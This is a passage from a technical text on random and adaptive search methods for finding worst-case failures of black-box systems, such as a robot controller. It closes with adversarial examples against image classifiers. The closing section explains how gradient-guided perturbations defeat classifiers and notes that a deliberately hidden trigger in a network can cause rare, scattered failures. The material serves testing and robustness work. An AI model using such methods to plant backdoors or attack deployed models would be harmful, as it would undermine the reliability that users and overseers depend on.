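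The box can fail even when all the kept inputs are close to the worst-case input. Suppose that each of them is equally likely to lie on either side of it along every coordinate. Along one coordinate, all $m$ inputs lie on the same side with probability $2^{1-m}$, and the box then excludes the worst-case input. With $d$ coordinates,

$$b_j \le d\,2^{1-m}.$$

For the robot's five readings and $m=10$ kept inputs, this bound is almost 0.01, twice the allowance for the whole stage. Keeping 12 inputs reduces it to 0.0024. The bound gets worse if the peak is lopsided, because the kept inputs then tend to lie on its gentler side.

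#### When the worst case lies on the boundary

The method fails when the worst-case input lies on the boundary of $X$. Random draws almost never land exactly on the boundary, so the smallest box around them excludes that input at the first contraction.

When the search maximizes $f(x)=x$ on the interval from 0 to 1 with 100 draws per stage, the best of the first 100 draws becomes the right-hand end of the new region, so no later draw can beat it. After ten stages and 1,000 evaluations, the result is still the best of the first 100 draws, which is on average about 0.01 below the maximum. The best of 1,000 uniform draws from the whole interval is on average about 0.001 below it.

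In several dimensions the loss is less complete, because the corner of the box can combine the highest readings from different inputs. But the box still excludes the corner of $X$, where the robot may well do worst.

Padding the box largely fixes this. In the example, suppose the search keeps the ten best draws and extends the region to the right by the distance between the lowest and highest of them, stopping at 1. Given the tenth-best draw, the other nine are independent and uniformly distributed between it and 1. The extended region excludes 1 only if all nine fall in the lower half of that interval, which has probability 1/512. The testers can also evaluate the corners of $X$ separately, since a five-dimensional cube has only 32 corners.

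### A narrow peak beside a broad hill

Consider an objective on the interval from 0 to 1 with a hill of height 0.9 and width 0.2, centred at 0.3, and a peak of height 1 and width 0.01, centred at 0.75:

$$f(x)=\max\left(0,\; 0.9\Bigl(1-\frac{|x-0.3|}{0.1}\Bigr),\; 1-\frac{|x-0.75|}{0.005}\right).$$

The search draws 100 inputs and keeps the best ten. Each draw has a 1% chance of hitting the peak, so all 100 miss it with probability $0.99^{100}$, or 37%. In the other 63% of searches, at least one draw hits it.

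On average, 20 draws land on the hill. The tenth-best draw usually has a value of about 0.48, so a draw that lands on the lower half of the peak ranks too low and is discarded. Only 42% of searches keep a draw from the peak. The new box then stretches from the hill to that draw, and if the draw is on the left slope of the peak, the box ends before the maximum at 0.75. One contraction therefore loses the maximum in 77% of searches, about twice the rate expected from $(1-p)^n$.

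In the 58% of searches that keep no hit, the box covers only part of the hill. All later draws come from this box, and after a few more stages their values all lie just below 0.9, so the search converges and reports 0.9. Drawing more inputs from the final box gives the same result, because the box no longer contains the peak.

In this example, pure random search with 1,000 uniform draws has a 63% chance of finding a value above 0.9, while a contraction search that spreads 1,000 evaluations over ten stages has at most about a 42% chance. Contraction does better when the highest peak also has the broadest base, because the kept inputs then gather around that peak from the start.

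Contraction also weakens the quantile guarantee. Of the 1,000 evaluations in the contraction search, only the first 100 are independent draws from all of $X$. With 95% confidence, they show that at most 3% of inputs score higher than the best value found. With 1,000 uniform draws from $X$, this bound would fall to 0.3%. Draws from later stages can raise the best value found, but they provide no information about how common higher values are outside their own boxes.

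Inputs with values above 0.9 lie within 0.0005 of the summit and have higher values than any input on the hill. If the search keeps its best 50 inputs, one draw above 0.9 on each side of the summit is enough to guarantee that the first contraction keeps the maximum. By the union bound, getting both with a failure probability of 0.005 takes 11,980 draws, compared with 528 for merely hitting the peak. Pure random search needs only 5,296 draws, less than half as many, to find a value within 0.1 of the maximum with the same confidence. The extra draws are worthwhile only if the testers want a much more accurate answer, which the later stages can provide with few further draws.

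Repeating the whole search from the start is a simpler remedy. If one search has a 20% chance of ending at the highest peak, 14 independent searches have about a 96% chance that at least one does. But the testers don't know a single search's chance of success, and they can't infer it from agreement between the searches. If the objective has a broad hill and a higher but narrow peak, all 14 searches can end on the hill.

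### Discarding a region only at a stated confidence

Contraction by ranking discards regions without testing whether they might contain the maximum. Probabilistic branch and bound adds such a test. It divides $X$ into subregions, samples them, and sorts them according to a target such as the worst 20% of inputs. As described in *The Interplay of Optimization and Machine Learning* (Maneekul, 2025), a University of Washington dissertation, the algorithm prunes a subregion if it appears to contain no part of the target, maintains it if it appears to lie entirely inside the target, and otherwise leaves it undecided and may divide it further.

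Pruning applies the quantile guarantee to one subregion. Suppose the testers divide the interval in the hill-and-peak example into ten equal parts and draw 51 inputs from the part between 0.7 and 0.8. If $f$ is zero at all 51, they can conclude with 99.5% confidence that $f$ is above zero on at most 10% of this part. The peak occupies exactly 10% of it, so they would wrongly dismiss the peak about once in 200 searches. Testing all ten parts this way takes 510 draws, and by the union bound the chance of making this kind of error in at least one part is at most 0.05.

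Testing the ten parts takes almost as many draws as the 528 that give uniform sampling a 99.5% chance of hitting the peak. The test keeps the search from discarding a part after only a few draws, but it does not reduce the number of draws needed to find a narrow peak. If the peak were ten times narrower, 51 draws from the part containing it would miss it with 60% probability, and the testers might then discard that part. They could still correctly say that at most 10% of the part has a value above zero.

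Maneekul derives probability bounds on the volume that the algorithm wrongly prunes or maintains, but these bounds don't limit how high $f$ rises in that volume. One of Maneekul's experiments uses 5,000 evaluations to approximate a target of 20% of the region, with a tolerance of 2.5% of the region's volume. The algorithm could discard a peak that covers 0.1% of the region and stay within that tolerance, which is 25 times larger than the peak.

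Maneekul's algorithm also allocates evaluations differently. The original version divided every subregion at each step, which produced many small ones that all needed samples. The new version divides only the subregions that look best or worst, and samples more often where the results are promising. Because earlier results now influence where the algorithm samples, the samples are no longer independent, so Maneekul adjusts the confidence intervals.

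### Contraction that provably keeps the maximum

Luo and Xu (2019), in *Contraction methods for continuous optimization*, define a contraction so that each new region must contain every global optimum, which means it can't discard the maximum. They regard the common practice of refining a grid around the previous best result as an informal kind of contraction that is "a bit too simple", because it lacks this requirement.

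Their method spreads inputs fairly evenly over the current region $D$ and fits a model $\hat f$ to the results. Let $b$ be the best value found, and choose a threshold $u$ below it, such as the median of the values. Restated for maximisation, the new region contains all inputs in $D$ with $\hat f(x) \ge u$. Luo and Xu prove that it keeps every global maximum if the model's error is small enough:

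$$|\hat f(x)-f(x)| \le b-u \quad\text{for all } x \text{ in } D.$$

A global maximum stays in the region because its true value is at least $b$, so its predicted value is at least $b-(b-u)=u$. With the median as the threshold, each contraction removes about half the volume. The method reuses earlier inputs that remain in the region and does not need to fit the model to inputs outside the region.

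The condition must hold at untested inputs too. In the hill-and-peak example, suppose no draw has hit the peak, $b=0.9$, and $u=0.45$. The model predicts a value near zero at 0.75, where the true value is 1. The error is about 1, well above the permitted 0.45, so the theorem does not apply, and the contraction discards the peak. Luo and Xu estimate the error by cross-validation: they fit the model without some of the tested inputs and check how well it predicts them. Here the model would pass this check in the flat part of the interval, because every tested input near the peak has a value of zero.

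A proof of success therefore has to restrict the class of functions. Luo and Xu assume, roughly, that the slowly varying part of $f$ dominates its finer details at each scale, so a coarse model is good enough for the first contraction and a finer one for the next. They divide continuous problems into those that a search can contract in logarithmic time, those that take polynomial time, and those that it can't contract effectively. For the first two classes, they prove that some sequence of contractions converges to the set of all global optima at a linear rate, meaning that the error shrinks by a constant factor each time. For their practical algorithm, they give bounds that hold with high probability and adjust the confidence of each contraction so that the total chance of an error stays below a fixed limit.

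A controller whose gap varies gently over the whole cube might belong to one of the contractible classes, but one with a rare software fault probably does not. The testers can't tell from the recorded values which kind they have, so their confidence in the contraction is only as justified as their assumption that $f$ is well behaved.

### Reserving part of the search for the whole region

The most general fix is to keep sampling the whole region. Devroye (1978), in *Progressive global random search of continuous functions*, analysed a search that gradually excludes parts of $X$ but chooses them more carefully than a search based on ranking. Brooks had proposed excluding a small sphere of fixed radius around every tested input. Devroye made the radius proportional to how far the input's value falls below the highest value found so far. If the factor is at most $1/L$, where $L$ is a valid Lipschitz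 constant, the spheres contain no input that exceeds that highest value.

At step $i$, the search draws uniformly from the remaining region with probability $\alpha_i$. Otherwise it may draw from any distribution at all, for example close to the best input so far or at the end of a few steps of gradient ascent. Devroye's proof shows that with a valid $L$, the probability of having found no near-optimal input after $n$ steps is at most

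$$\exp\left(-V_d\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{2L}\right)^d\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i\right).$$

The factor in front of the sum is the lower bound on the peak size for a worst case in a corner. The bound depends only on the sum of the $\alpha_i$, not on how well the local part of the search works. This sum grows very slowly if the share shrinks like $1/i$, as in Žilinskas and Zhigljavsky's example.

If $L$ is unknown, Devroye lets the factor shrink towards zero as the search goes on. It eventually falls below $1/L$, and the search converges, but the testers don't know when that happens and have no guarantee for a fixed number of evaluations. He warns against using the steepest slope seen so far as the estimate of $L$. In the hill-and-peak example, the hill has a slope of 9 and the peak a slope of 200. A search that has found only the hill would estimate $L$ as 9, exclude everything within about 0.1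 of each input with a value of zero, and almost certainly remove the peak.

A fixed reserved share avoids the need for $L$. Suppose that each draw comes from the whole of $X$ with probability $a$ and from the contracted region otherwise. Whatever has happened before, the next draw lands in the near-optimal set with probability at least $ap$, so

$$\delta \le (1-ap)^n.$$

The bound holds even though the contracted region depends on earlier results. It also does not need the conditions on ranking and on the box, because the search only has to record the best input it has tested and does not have to keep a hit inside a region.

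With $p=0.001$ and $a=0.2$, the search needs 23,024 evaluations for a 99% chance of a near-optimal result, about five times the 4,603 that pure random search needs. But it can use about 80% of its evaluations for contraction, and if $f$ is well behaved, it will find the maximum long before it reaches 23,024. Reducing $a$ to 0.05 leaves more evaluations for contraction but raises the number needed for the same guarantee to 92,102.

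A reserved draw that lands on the foot of a peak can go to waste. In the hill-and-peak example, a draw with a value of 0.3 doesn't beat the hill, so it changes neither the record nor the contracted region. Starting a local climb from every reserved draw avoids this, because $p$ then becomes the share covered by the peak's whole base, as in multistart. This raises $p$ from 0.001 to 0.01 in the example. With $a=0.2$, a 99% chance of success then takes 2,301 draws instead of 23,024, plus the evaluations for about 460 climbs.

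## Sampling only where a higher value is still possible

Region contraction can lose the worst-case input because it discards every part of $X$ where no good draw landed. A search avoids this if it discards only inputs that cannot exceed the highest value found so far. Pure adaptive search draws each new input from the improving set, but it needs a sampler that nobody can build for a general black box. LIPO instead uses a Lipschitz constant to skip inputs that earlier results have ruled out.

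### Pure adaptive search

Pure adaptive search draws its first input uniformly from $X$ and every later one uniformly from the improving set, so each input has a higher value than all earlier ones. *Implementing pure adaptive search for global optimization using Markov chain sampling* (Reaume, Romeijn and Smith, 1999) traces the method to work by Patel, Smith and Zabinsky on convex problems. Zabinsky and Smith extended it to a much larger class of problems in 1992.

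The number of draws it needs follows from how fast the improving set shrinks. Let $u_k$ be that set's share of $X$ after $k$ draws, with $u_0=1$. If no two inputs tie, a uniform draw from the improving set is equally likely to have any rank within it. The new share is therefore the old one multiplied by a random number $U$ that is uniform between 0 and 1, and

$$\ln\frac{1}{u_k} = \ln\frac{1}{U_1}+\dots+\ln\frac{1}{U_k}.$$

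Each term on the right is an exponential variable with mean 1. The search reaches the near-optimal set when $u_k$ falls below $p$, which means when the sum passes $\ln(1/p)$. The number of terms that fit below that level has a Poisson distribution with mean $\ln(1/p)$, and one more draw crosses it. Hence

$$E[N] = 1+\ln\frac{1}{p}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(N)=\ln\frac{1}{p}.$$

For $p=0.000001$, pure adaptive search takes 14.8 draws on average, with a standard deviation of 3.7, and has a 99% chance of success within 24 draws. Pure random search takes a million draws on average and needs 4.6 million for a 99% chance. If the peak is a million times smaller, pure adaptive search needs only 14 more draws.

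For a Lipschitz function on a convex region, a lower bound on $p$ turns this into a bound that contains the dimension. Let $D$ be the diameter of $X$, the largest distance between any two of its inputs, and shrink $X$ towards the worst-case input by the factor $\varepsilon/(LD)$. Because $X$ is convex, the small copy lies inside it. Every point of the copy is within $\varepsilon/L$ of the worst-case input and is therefore near-optimal, so $p \ge (\varepsilon/(LD))^d$ and

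$$E[N] \le 1 + d\,\ln\frac{LD}{\varepsilon}.$$

This bound on $p$ is looser than the one from a ball, but it holds wherever the maximum lies. For the delivery robot with $L=5$ and a tolerance of 5 centimetres, pure adaptive search needs at most 28 draws on average. With twenty readings and the same $L$, it needs at most 123, whereas uniform sampling could need up to $10^{53}$ under the same bound on $p$. The bound for pure adaptive search grows linearly in $d$ only if $L$ and $D$ stay fixed. In the unit cube, the diameter $D$ is $\sqrt d$, so the bound grows slightly faster than linearly, by a logarithmic factor.

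### Why the saving is not free

Suppose the testers run pure random search and keep only the draws that set a new record. Given the previous record, each of these draws is uniformly distributed over the inputs that beat it, which is how pure adaptive search chooses its next input. The two sequences of values therefore have the same joint distribution. Yee (2003) gives the proof in *Pure Adaptive Search in Global Optimization*, a presentation of Zabinsky and Smith's paper.

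Pure adaptive search is pure random search that counts only the records, meaning the draws that beat every earlier value. The $i$-th uniform draw sets a record with probability $1/i$, so a million draws produce about 14.4 records on average. Zabinsky and Smith showed that the $k$-th record comes after roughly $e^k$ draws, in the sense that the logarithm of its position divided by $k$ tends to 1.

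The obvious way to sample the improving set is by rejection, which means drawing uniformly from $X$ until an input beats the record. The testers have to simulate each input to find out whether it beats the record, so when the improving set covers a hundred-thousandth of the cube, the next improvement takes 100,000 simulations on average. Searching by rejection is the same as pure random search, so the whole search still takes $1/p$ simulations on average.

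If an objective is zero everywhere except on one tiny cone and the first draw lands on the flat part, the second must land in the cone. Drawing such a point requires knowing where the cone is. Yee uses a similar function to show why every draw must be a strict improvement. If the search also accepts ties, it can keep drawing points from the flat part, and the expected number of draws grows exponentially with the dimension. He ends by asking whether the linear bound is too good to be true.

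### Searches that sometimes fail to improve

Hesitant adaptive search is a more forgiving version. At each step it improves with some probability $b$, in which case it draws from the improving set, and otherwise it stays where it is. Zabinsky and Linz (2023), in *Hesitant adaptive search with estimation and quantile adaptive search for global optimization*, give the expected number of steps as an integral. For uniform sampling, with $b$ written as a function of the improving share $u$, it becomes

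$$E[N] = 1+\int_p^1 \frac{du}{u\,b(u)}.$$

The table evaluates this for $p=0.000001$.

| Chance of improving when the improving share is $u$ | Expected steps |
|---|---|
| 1 (pure adaptive search) | 14.8 |
| 0.1 at every stage | 139 |
| $\sqrt{u}$ | 1,999 |
| $u$ (pure random search) | 1,000,000 |

A search can be fast without improving at every step, but its chance of improving must not fall toward zero as the improving set shrinks. If that chance is a constant $B$, the expected number of steps is $1+(1/B)\ln(1/p)$, which is still linear in dimension for Lipschitz functions.

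The formula also requires each success to be drawn uniformly from the whole improving set. A local climb may improve at nearly every step and still not meet this requirement, because all its successes come from one hill. In that case $b$ is close to 1 and the formula gives about 15 steps, but the climb may never reach the higher peak.

### Approximating the sampler with a random walk

A random walk can sample a region without a formula for it. In hit-and-run sampling, each move follows a line in a random direction through the current point, to a point chosen uniformly from the part of the line inside the region. After many moves, the walk's position is close to uniformly distributed over the region. Reaume and colleagues describe a variant on a cube that moves only along the coordinate axes. Its position is exactly uniform once it has moved along every axis, and this takes about 11 moves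 on average in five dimensions and 72 in twenty.

When the system is a black box, the testers have to run simulations to find where the line enters and leaves the improving set. The walk may also stop before its distribution is close enough to uniform. Reaume and colleagues add this error to the search's own failure probability. If each draw's distribution gives every set a probability within $\eta$ of the uniform one, then $K$ draws are all as good as exact with probability at least $1-K\eta$. For $p=0.000001$, 24 exact draws have a 0.8% chance of failing. With $\eta=0.0004$, the total rises to at most 1.8%.

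For convex problems, they proved that such a search takes polynomial time when it uses a random walk with short steps. In terms of maximisation, the improving set in these problems is always a convex region around a single peak, so a method that follows the slope would also do well. For Lipschitz functions in general, their bound is the number of draws times the number of evaluations needed to sample the improving set once. The latter must be exponential in $d$ in the worst case, since no method can find a narrow cone with fewer evaluations.

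The two-reading example has a rounded peak at $c$ and a faulty disc of radius 0.01. If the disc is 0.4 away from $c$, exact pure adaptive search lands in it after about nine draws on average, because each improving draw on the rounded peak shrinks the region left to sample and the disc becomes a larger part of it. But once the record is above $-0.96$, the improving set consists of two separate discs, and a walk with short steps can't cross from one to the other. A single uniform draw has about a 50% chance of setting such a record, after which the walk closes in on $c$ and reports a safe gap of 80 centimetres.

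Hit-and-run can jump the gap if it picks a line that crosses the faulty disc. About 1.6% of lines through $c$ cross it. In five dimensions, about one line in 7 million crosses a faulty ball of the same radius at the same distance.

A sampler that never enters the faulty disc is within the tolerance of 0.0004 at first, because the disc covers only 0.0314% of the square. By the time the disc around $c$ has also shrunk to a radius of 0.01, the sampler cannot reach half of the improving set and is far outside the tolerance, but the recorded values don't show this change.

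### Annealing, partitions and noise

Annealing adaptive search, an idealised form of simulated annealing, always samples from all of $X$, using a Boltzmann distribution with density proportional to $e^{f(x)/T}$. Lowering the temperature $T$ makes points with high values more likely to be drawn. *Branching Adaptive Surrogate Search Optimization (BASSO)* (Maneekul, Zabinsky and Pedrielli, 2025) reports that the method achieves the bound linear in dimension if $T$ follows a suitable schedule, but that exact sampling from this distribution remains impractical.

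In the hill-and-peak example of the previous section, the ratio of the narrow peak's probability to the hill's is about $0.045\,e^{0.1/T}$ at low temperatures. The hill has most of the probability at $T=0.1$, but the peak has 99.9% of it at $T=0.01$, so an exact sampler at that temperature would find the peak almost at once. A random walk that is on the hill when the temperature drops would have to cross a wide stretch where $f$ is zero to reach the peak, and at $T=0.01$ it almost never accepts a step from the hill into that stretch.

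The BASSO framework replaces the temperature with a partition of $X$ and a probability of sampling from each part. Its bound of $1+(d/B)\ln(LD/\varepsilon)$ rests on two main assumptions besides the Lipschitz constant. First, the probabilities must shift towards the parts that contain still better values as the record improves. Second, any model that picks inputs within a part must do at least as well as uniform draws there. Here $B$ is a lower bound on the chance of improving until the search is within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum. The assumptions alone guarantee only that this chance is at least $p$, and with $B=p$ the bound is worse than the one for pure random search. The linear growth in $d$ therefore depends on a $B$ that nobody has established in advance.

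Maneekul and colleagues checked the assumption about the probabilities on two test functions in two and five dimensions, using four rules for updating them. Even the best rule appeared to violate the assumption once on one function and four times on the other. In tests with up to 1,000 dimensions, none of the algorithms scaled as well as the theory allows. At 100 dimensions, all of them had difficulty with two functions whose number of local optima grows exponentially with the dimension.

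Zabinsky and Linz extended the analysis to noisy measurements. In terms of the robot, the testers average $R$ simulations of each input and set the threshold for the next draw somewhat below the record's average, so that with probability at least $1-\alpha$ it is no higher than the record's true value. Let $q$ be the smallest fraction of the inputs above this cautious threshold that really beat the record, and let $\gamma$ be the smallest chance that the search draws from above the threshold. The expected number of steps is then at most

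$$1+\frac{1}{\gamma(1-\alpha)q}\,\ln\frac{1}{p}.$$

The proof assumes normally distributed noise of known size and an underlying sampling distribution at least as good as the uniform one. If everything else stays fixed, the required $R$ grows with the square of the dimension, so for Lipschitz functions the total number of evaluations grows with the cube of the dimension. One of the quantities held fixed is the radius of the largest ball around the optimum that fits in the near-optimal set, and $R$ is inversely proportional to the square of that radius.

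More precise measurements save too few steps to justify the extra simulations. With $\gamma=0.5$, $\alpha=0.05$ and $p=0.000001$, raising $q$ from 0.5 to 0.9 reduces the bound from 59 steps to 33, but in five dimensions it multiplies the simulations per step by at least 49. Zabinsky and Linz conclude that it is better to work on sampling improving points than on refining the estimates.

They proved the same bound for quantile adaptive search, which samples from all of $X$ but aims at a shrinking top fraction of inputs. They assume that every sampling distribution is at least as good as the uniform one, that the chance of improving never falls below $\gamma$, and that a better record never makes further improvement less likely. The last condition rules out a search that gets stuck on a local peak, which is the failure that testers of a black box with a hidden fault would want a guarantee against.

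### LIPO and the use of a Lipschitz constant

With a valid Lipschitz constant, the testers can reject some inputs without running a simulation, as Devroye's search does with its excluded spheres. Malherbe and Vayatis (2017), in *Global optimization of Lipschitz functions*, built the algorithm LIPO on the same idea. It draws a candidate $x$ uniformly from $X$ and evaluates it only if the values at the tested inputs $x_i$ allow it to match the record:

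$$\min_{i}\bigl(f(x_i)+L\|x-x_i\|\bigr) \;\ge\; \max_{i} f(x_i).$$

Otherwise it discards the candidate and draws another. Rejections cost some distance calculations but no function evaluations, unlike in pure adaptive search by rejection.

With a valid $L$, LIPO never rejects an input that beats the record, and it never rejects a global maximiser, as *LIPO+* (2024) also notes. Until LIPO evaluates a near-optimal input, every such input beats the record and so passes the test. Each evaluation until then is a uniform draw from a region that contains the whole near-optimal set, so it lands in that set with probability at least $p$. The probability that $n$ evaluations all miss the set is therefore at most $(1-p)^n$. Malherbe and Vayatis proved the stronger result that LIPO's record is at least as likely as that of pure random search to reach any given value.

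LIPO's advantage over pure random search depends on how much of the cube it can exclude. Suppose the robot's record is a gap of 80 centimetres and another input gave a gap of 1.8 metres. With $L=5$, the second input rules out a ball of radius 0.2 around it, with a volume of 0.0017 in five dimensions. If all 299 results excluded balls of this size, they would rule out at most half of the cube. In twenty dimensions the same ball has a volume of $2.7\times10^{-16}$, so even a million evaluations exclude practically nothing, and LIPO samples like pure random search while requiring more computation.

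The general guarantee reflects this. With probability at least $1-\delta$, LIPO's shortfall from the maximum is at most

$$L D\left(\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}\right)^{1/d}.$$

For the robot, a million evaluations guarantee with 99% confidence a result within 96 centimetres of the maximum. Malherbe and Vayatis point out that the bound shows no improvement over pure random search and that improving it significantly would require further assumptions.

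One such assumption is that $f$ falls away from a unique maximum at a rate of at least $c$ in every direction, so that $f^*-f(x) \ge c\,\|x-x^*\|$ throughout $X$. This rules out distant peaks of nearly the same height. The shortfall then decreases exponentially with $n$, but the constants in the bound make the guaranteed decrease very slow. For a perfect cone with $c=L$, the guaranteed shortfall halves about every 1,800 evaluations in two dimensions and about every 118 million in five. Malherbe and Vayatis warn that their constants may not be the best possible, so LIPO could be much faster on such functions than they proved.

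### When the constant is too small

If $L$ is too large, LIPO excludes less of the space than it could, but the guarantee still holds. If $L$ is too small, LIPO can exclude the highest peak. In the hill-and-peak example, the true constant is 200. Suppose the search uses 150 and has already found the top of the hill, at 0.9. It then tests an input 0.004 away from the summit of the narrow peak and gets the value 0.2. With the constant 150, LIPO assumes that no input within $0.7/150=0.0047$ of the tested input can reach 0.9. Every input with a value above 0.9 is within 0.0045 of the tested input, so the search rejects all of them from then on. The bound $(1-p)^n$ no longer applies, and more evaluations can't restore it as long as the constant stays at 150.

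AdaLIPO, the version for an unknown constant, estimates $L$ during the search. With a fixed probability, it evaluates a uniform draw from all of $X$. Otherwise it takes a LIPO step with its current estimate. This estimate is the steepest slope between any two tested inputs, rounded up to the next value on a preset scale such as the powers of 2. Rounding up means the estimate can reach a valid value after finitely many evaluations, because the steepest slope itself would usually remain slightly below $L$.

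Devroye's warning about relying on the steepest slope seen so far still applies. Inputs on the hill alone give an estimate of at most 16. If a draw then lands on the narrow peak with a value of 0.3, and the nearest tested input is 0.02 away with a value of zero, the slope between them is only 15. The estimate therefore stays at 16, and the LIPO steps exclude everything within 0.0375 of the new input, including the summit. But AdaLIPO recalculates the excluded region each time its estimate rises, so a later pair of closer inputs can allow sampling there again.

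Malherbe and Vayatis proved guarantees for AdaLIPO similar to those for LIPO, but the AdaLIPO guarantees depend on its estimate of the Lipschitz constant eventually becoming valid. Until then, the only firm guarantee is the bound $(1-ap)^n$ for a search that reserves a share $a$ of its evaluations for uniform draws.

ECP (2025), short for *Every Call is Precious*, applies LIPO's test without estimating $L$. It uses a trial slope that starts very low. It multiplies the slope by a factor greater than 1 after each evaluation, and also raises it when the test rejects too many candidates. At first, ECP evaluates only inputs that look promising under an unrealistically small constant, but this restriction loosens as the slope grows.

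A simple guarantee follows from this rule. If the slope starts at $s$ and grows by a factor of at least $\tau$ per evaluation, it reaches $L$ after at most $m=\ln(L/s)/\ln\tau$ evaluations, rounded up. From then on the test is valid, and

$$\delta \le (1-p)^{n-m}.$$

Take $s=0.01$ and $\tau=1.1$ in the hill-and-peak example. The slope reaches 200 after at most 104 evaluations, so 4,707 evaluations give a 99% chance of a value within 0.1 of the maximum. Uniform draws need 4,603 for the same chance, so not knowing $L$ adds only 104 evaluations here. But with a budget of 50 evaluations, the slope may still be too low at the end, and this argument then gives no guarantee. If the slope rises far above $L$, the test excludes almost nothing and ECP becomes pure random search. The testers also can't calculate $m$ without a bound on $L$. A steeper, narrower peak lowers $p$ much faster than it raises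 $m$.

### Lower bounds

Without a bound on $L$, no rule for choosing the slope can guarantee a small loss after a fixed number of evaluations. Malherbe and Vayatis proved that for any algorithm, any number of evaluations and any loss value, there is a Lipschitz function on which the algorithm's loss is at least that large with probability at least $1-\delta$. This extends the argument about a cone hidden between the tested inputs to algorithms that choose their inputs at random. They also showed that an algorithm converges on all Lipschitz functions only if its tested inputs eventually come arbitrarily close to every point of $X$. AdaLIPO meets this condition through its uniform draws, and ECP meets it by letting the slope grow. LIPO with a fixed constant may not meet it, so it can converge to the wrong value when the constant is too small.

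Even when $L$ is known, no algorithm's expected shortfall can decrease faster than $n^{-1/d}$ on objectives that are flat except for a narrow spike in the shape of a cone. A rare software fault in a controller is very much like such a spike. Malherbe and Vayatis consider these spikes to be of little practical interest, which may be true for tuning problems.

Even on easy functions, LIPO with a valid constant can't progress faster than pure adaptive search, because it draws uniformly from a region at least as large as the improving set. Pure adaptive search reduces the logarithm of the improving share by 1 per draw on average. After $n$ evaluations in $d$ dimensions, the improving share is therefore typically no smaller than about $e^{-n}$, and the improving set's width no smaller than about $e^{-n/d}$. Halving the distance to the maximum then takes at least about $0.69d$ evaluations, or 14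 in twenty dimensions. Malherbe and Vayatis give a precise version of this limit for functions that have a single maximum and decrease away from it at or above some minimum rate.

A similar limit applies to randomised direct search, the family of methods that use function values only to see which input is better. If a method compares each new input with the best one so far, every evaluation has two possible outcomes, so for a fixed series of random numbers, $n$ evaluations can lead to at most $2^n$ different final answers. The robot's cube can be divided into $50^5$, or 312.5 million, small cubes with sides of 0.02, and the worst-case input might be at the centre of any of them. An answer within 0.01 of one centre is not within 0.01 of another, so $2^n$ answers can cover at most $2^n$ centres. Averaged over the centres, the chance of success is therefore at most $2^n/50^5$, however the method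 uses randomness.

To have a 99% chance of finding the worst case wherever it is, such a method needs at least 29 evaluations in five dimensions and 113 in twenty. This limit applies even to a single smooth hill, where a good direct search may come reasonably close to it. On a flat objective with one narrow cone, almost every comparison is a tie, which gives the search no information about where to look next.

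## How large the failure regions of trained models are

If an objective is flat except for one narrow cone, random search will almost never find the cone. Whether random search works on a trained neural network depends on how much of the input region the network fails on, and whether the objective slopes towards those failures from elsewhere. For image classifiers, the inputs near a given image that cause failures can occupy so little of the surrounding space that uniform sampling would practically never find one. A search that follows the slope may still reach one in a few steps.

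### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make a model fail. The change can be too small for a person to notice. The usual target is an image classifier, a network that scores every possible label and returns the highest-scoring one.

Let $x_0$ be an image that the classifier labels correctly, and let $X$ contain all images within a straight-line distance $r$ of it. The objective $f(x)$ is the highest score of any wrong label minus the score of the right one, so the classifier fails where $f(x) \ge 0$. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) uses this objective, following Webb and colleagues (2018), and measures vulnerability by the probability that a random change to $x_0$ causes a failure. This failure probability replaces the peak size $p$ in the sample-size formula because the testers are now looking for any failure,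 not only the worst one.

### A flat boundary in many dimensions

The decision boundary is the surface where $f=0$. Suppose it is flat and lies at distance $D$ from $x_0$, and the testers draw uniformly from the ball of radius $r$. The failure region is then the cap that the boundary cuts off the ball. Every point of the cap lies within $\sqrt{r^2-D^2}$ of the boundary point nearest to $x_0$, so the cap fits inside a smaller ball and

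$$p \le \left(1-\frac{D^2}{r^2}\right)^{d/2} \le \exp\left(-\frac{d}{2}\left(\frac{D}{r}\right)^2\right).$$

CIFAR-10 is a standard dataset of images in ten classes, each with 32 by 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, so $d=3{,}072$. If the boundary lies a fifth of the way from the centre of the ball to its edge, $p$ is at most about $2\times10^{-27}$. To have a 99% chance of finding a failure, the testers would need more than $2\times10^{27}$ draws, which would take 70 billion years at a billion draws per second.

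The exact share is about a hundred times smaller. The table lists the exact share for $D/r=0.2$ in several dimensions, including 784, the number of pixels in each MNIST image of a handwritten digit.

| Dimension $d$ | Failing share of the ball | Draws for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.32 | 13 |
| 20 | 0.18 | 24 |
| 100 | 0.021 | about 210 |
| 784 | $7.6\times10^{-9}$ | about 600 million |
| 3,072 | $2.1\times10^{-29}$ | $2.2\times10^{29}$ |

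At its deepest, the failure region extends across four fifths of the ball's radius. Uniform draws miss it because a random change in a high-dimensional space is nearly perpendicular to any direction fixed in advance. A random change of length $r$ typically moves the image only about $r/\sqrt d$ towards or away from the boundary. For CIFAR-10 that is $r/55$, but the boundary is $r/5$ away.

Finding a failure is much easier for testers who can calculate the gradient of $f$. If $f$ is linear, the gradient at $x_0$ points straight at the boundary, and one step slightly longer than $D$ in that direction makes the classifier fail. Testers who can only evaluate $f$ can work out the gradient with 3,073 evaluations by changing one input value at a time.

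### Failures that depend on a few values or lie scattered

Failures can be common even in high dimension if they depend on only a few values. Suppose the testers instead allow each of the 3,072 values to change by at most $\epsilon$, so that $X$ is a cube around the image. If the classifier fails whenever one particular value rises by more than $0.2\epsilon$, the failure region covers 40% of the cube, and ten draws have a 99% chance of hitting it.

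Suppose all the values matter equally and each has a harmful direction, up or down. The classifier fails when the average change in the harmful direction exceeds $0.2\epsilon$. In a random draw, the harmful and harmless changes almost cancel. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of independent variables, limits the failure probability to at most $\exp(-d\cdot0.2^2/2)$, which is $2\times10^{-27}$ again. But an attacker who moves every value by $\epsilon$ in its harmful direction raises the average to $\epsilon$, five times the threshold. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls this calculation the cleanest explanation of why adversarial examples are not numerical accidents. If a model relies on many weak features, a tiny change to each value can shift all the features in the harmful direction at once.

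Failures can also be scattered through $X$ in small regions. A uniform draw is as likely to hit one of them as to hit a single region of the same total volume, but the gradient at $x_0$ doesn't help find them if $f$ is flat between them. If they also cover only $10^{-27}$ of $X$, neither method works. A trigger deliberately hidden in a network can cause failures like this.

### Comparing random noise with worst-case changes

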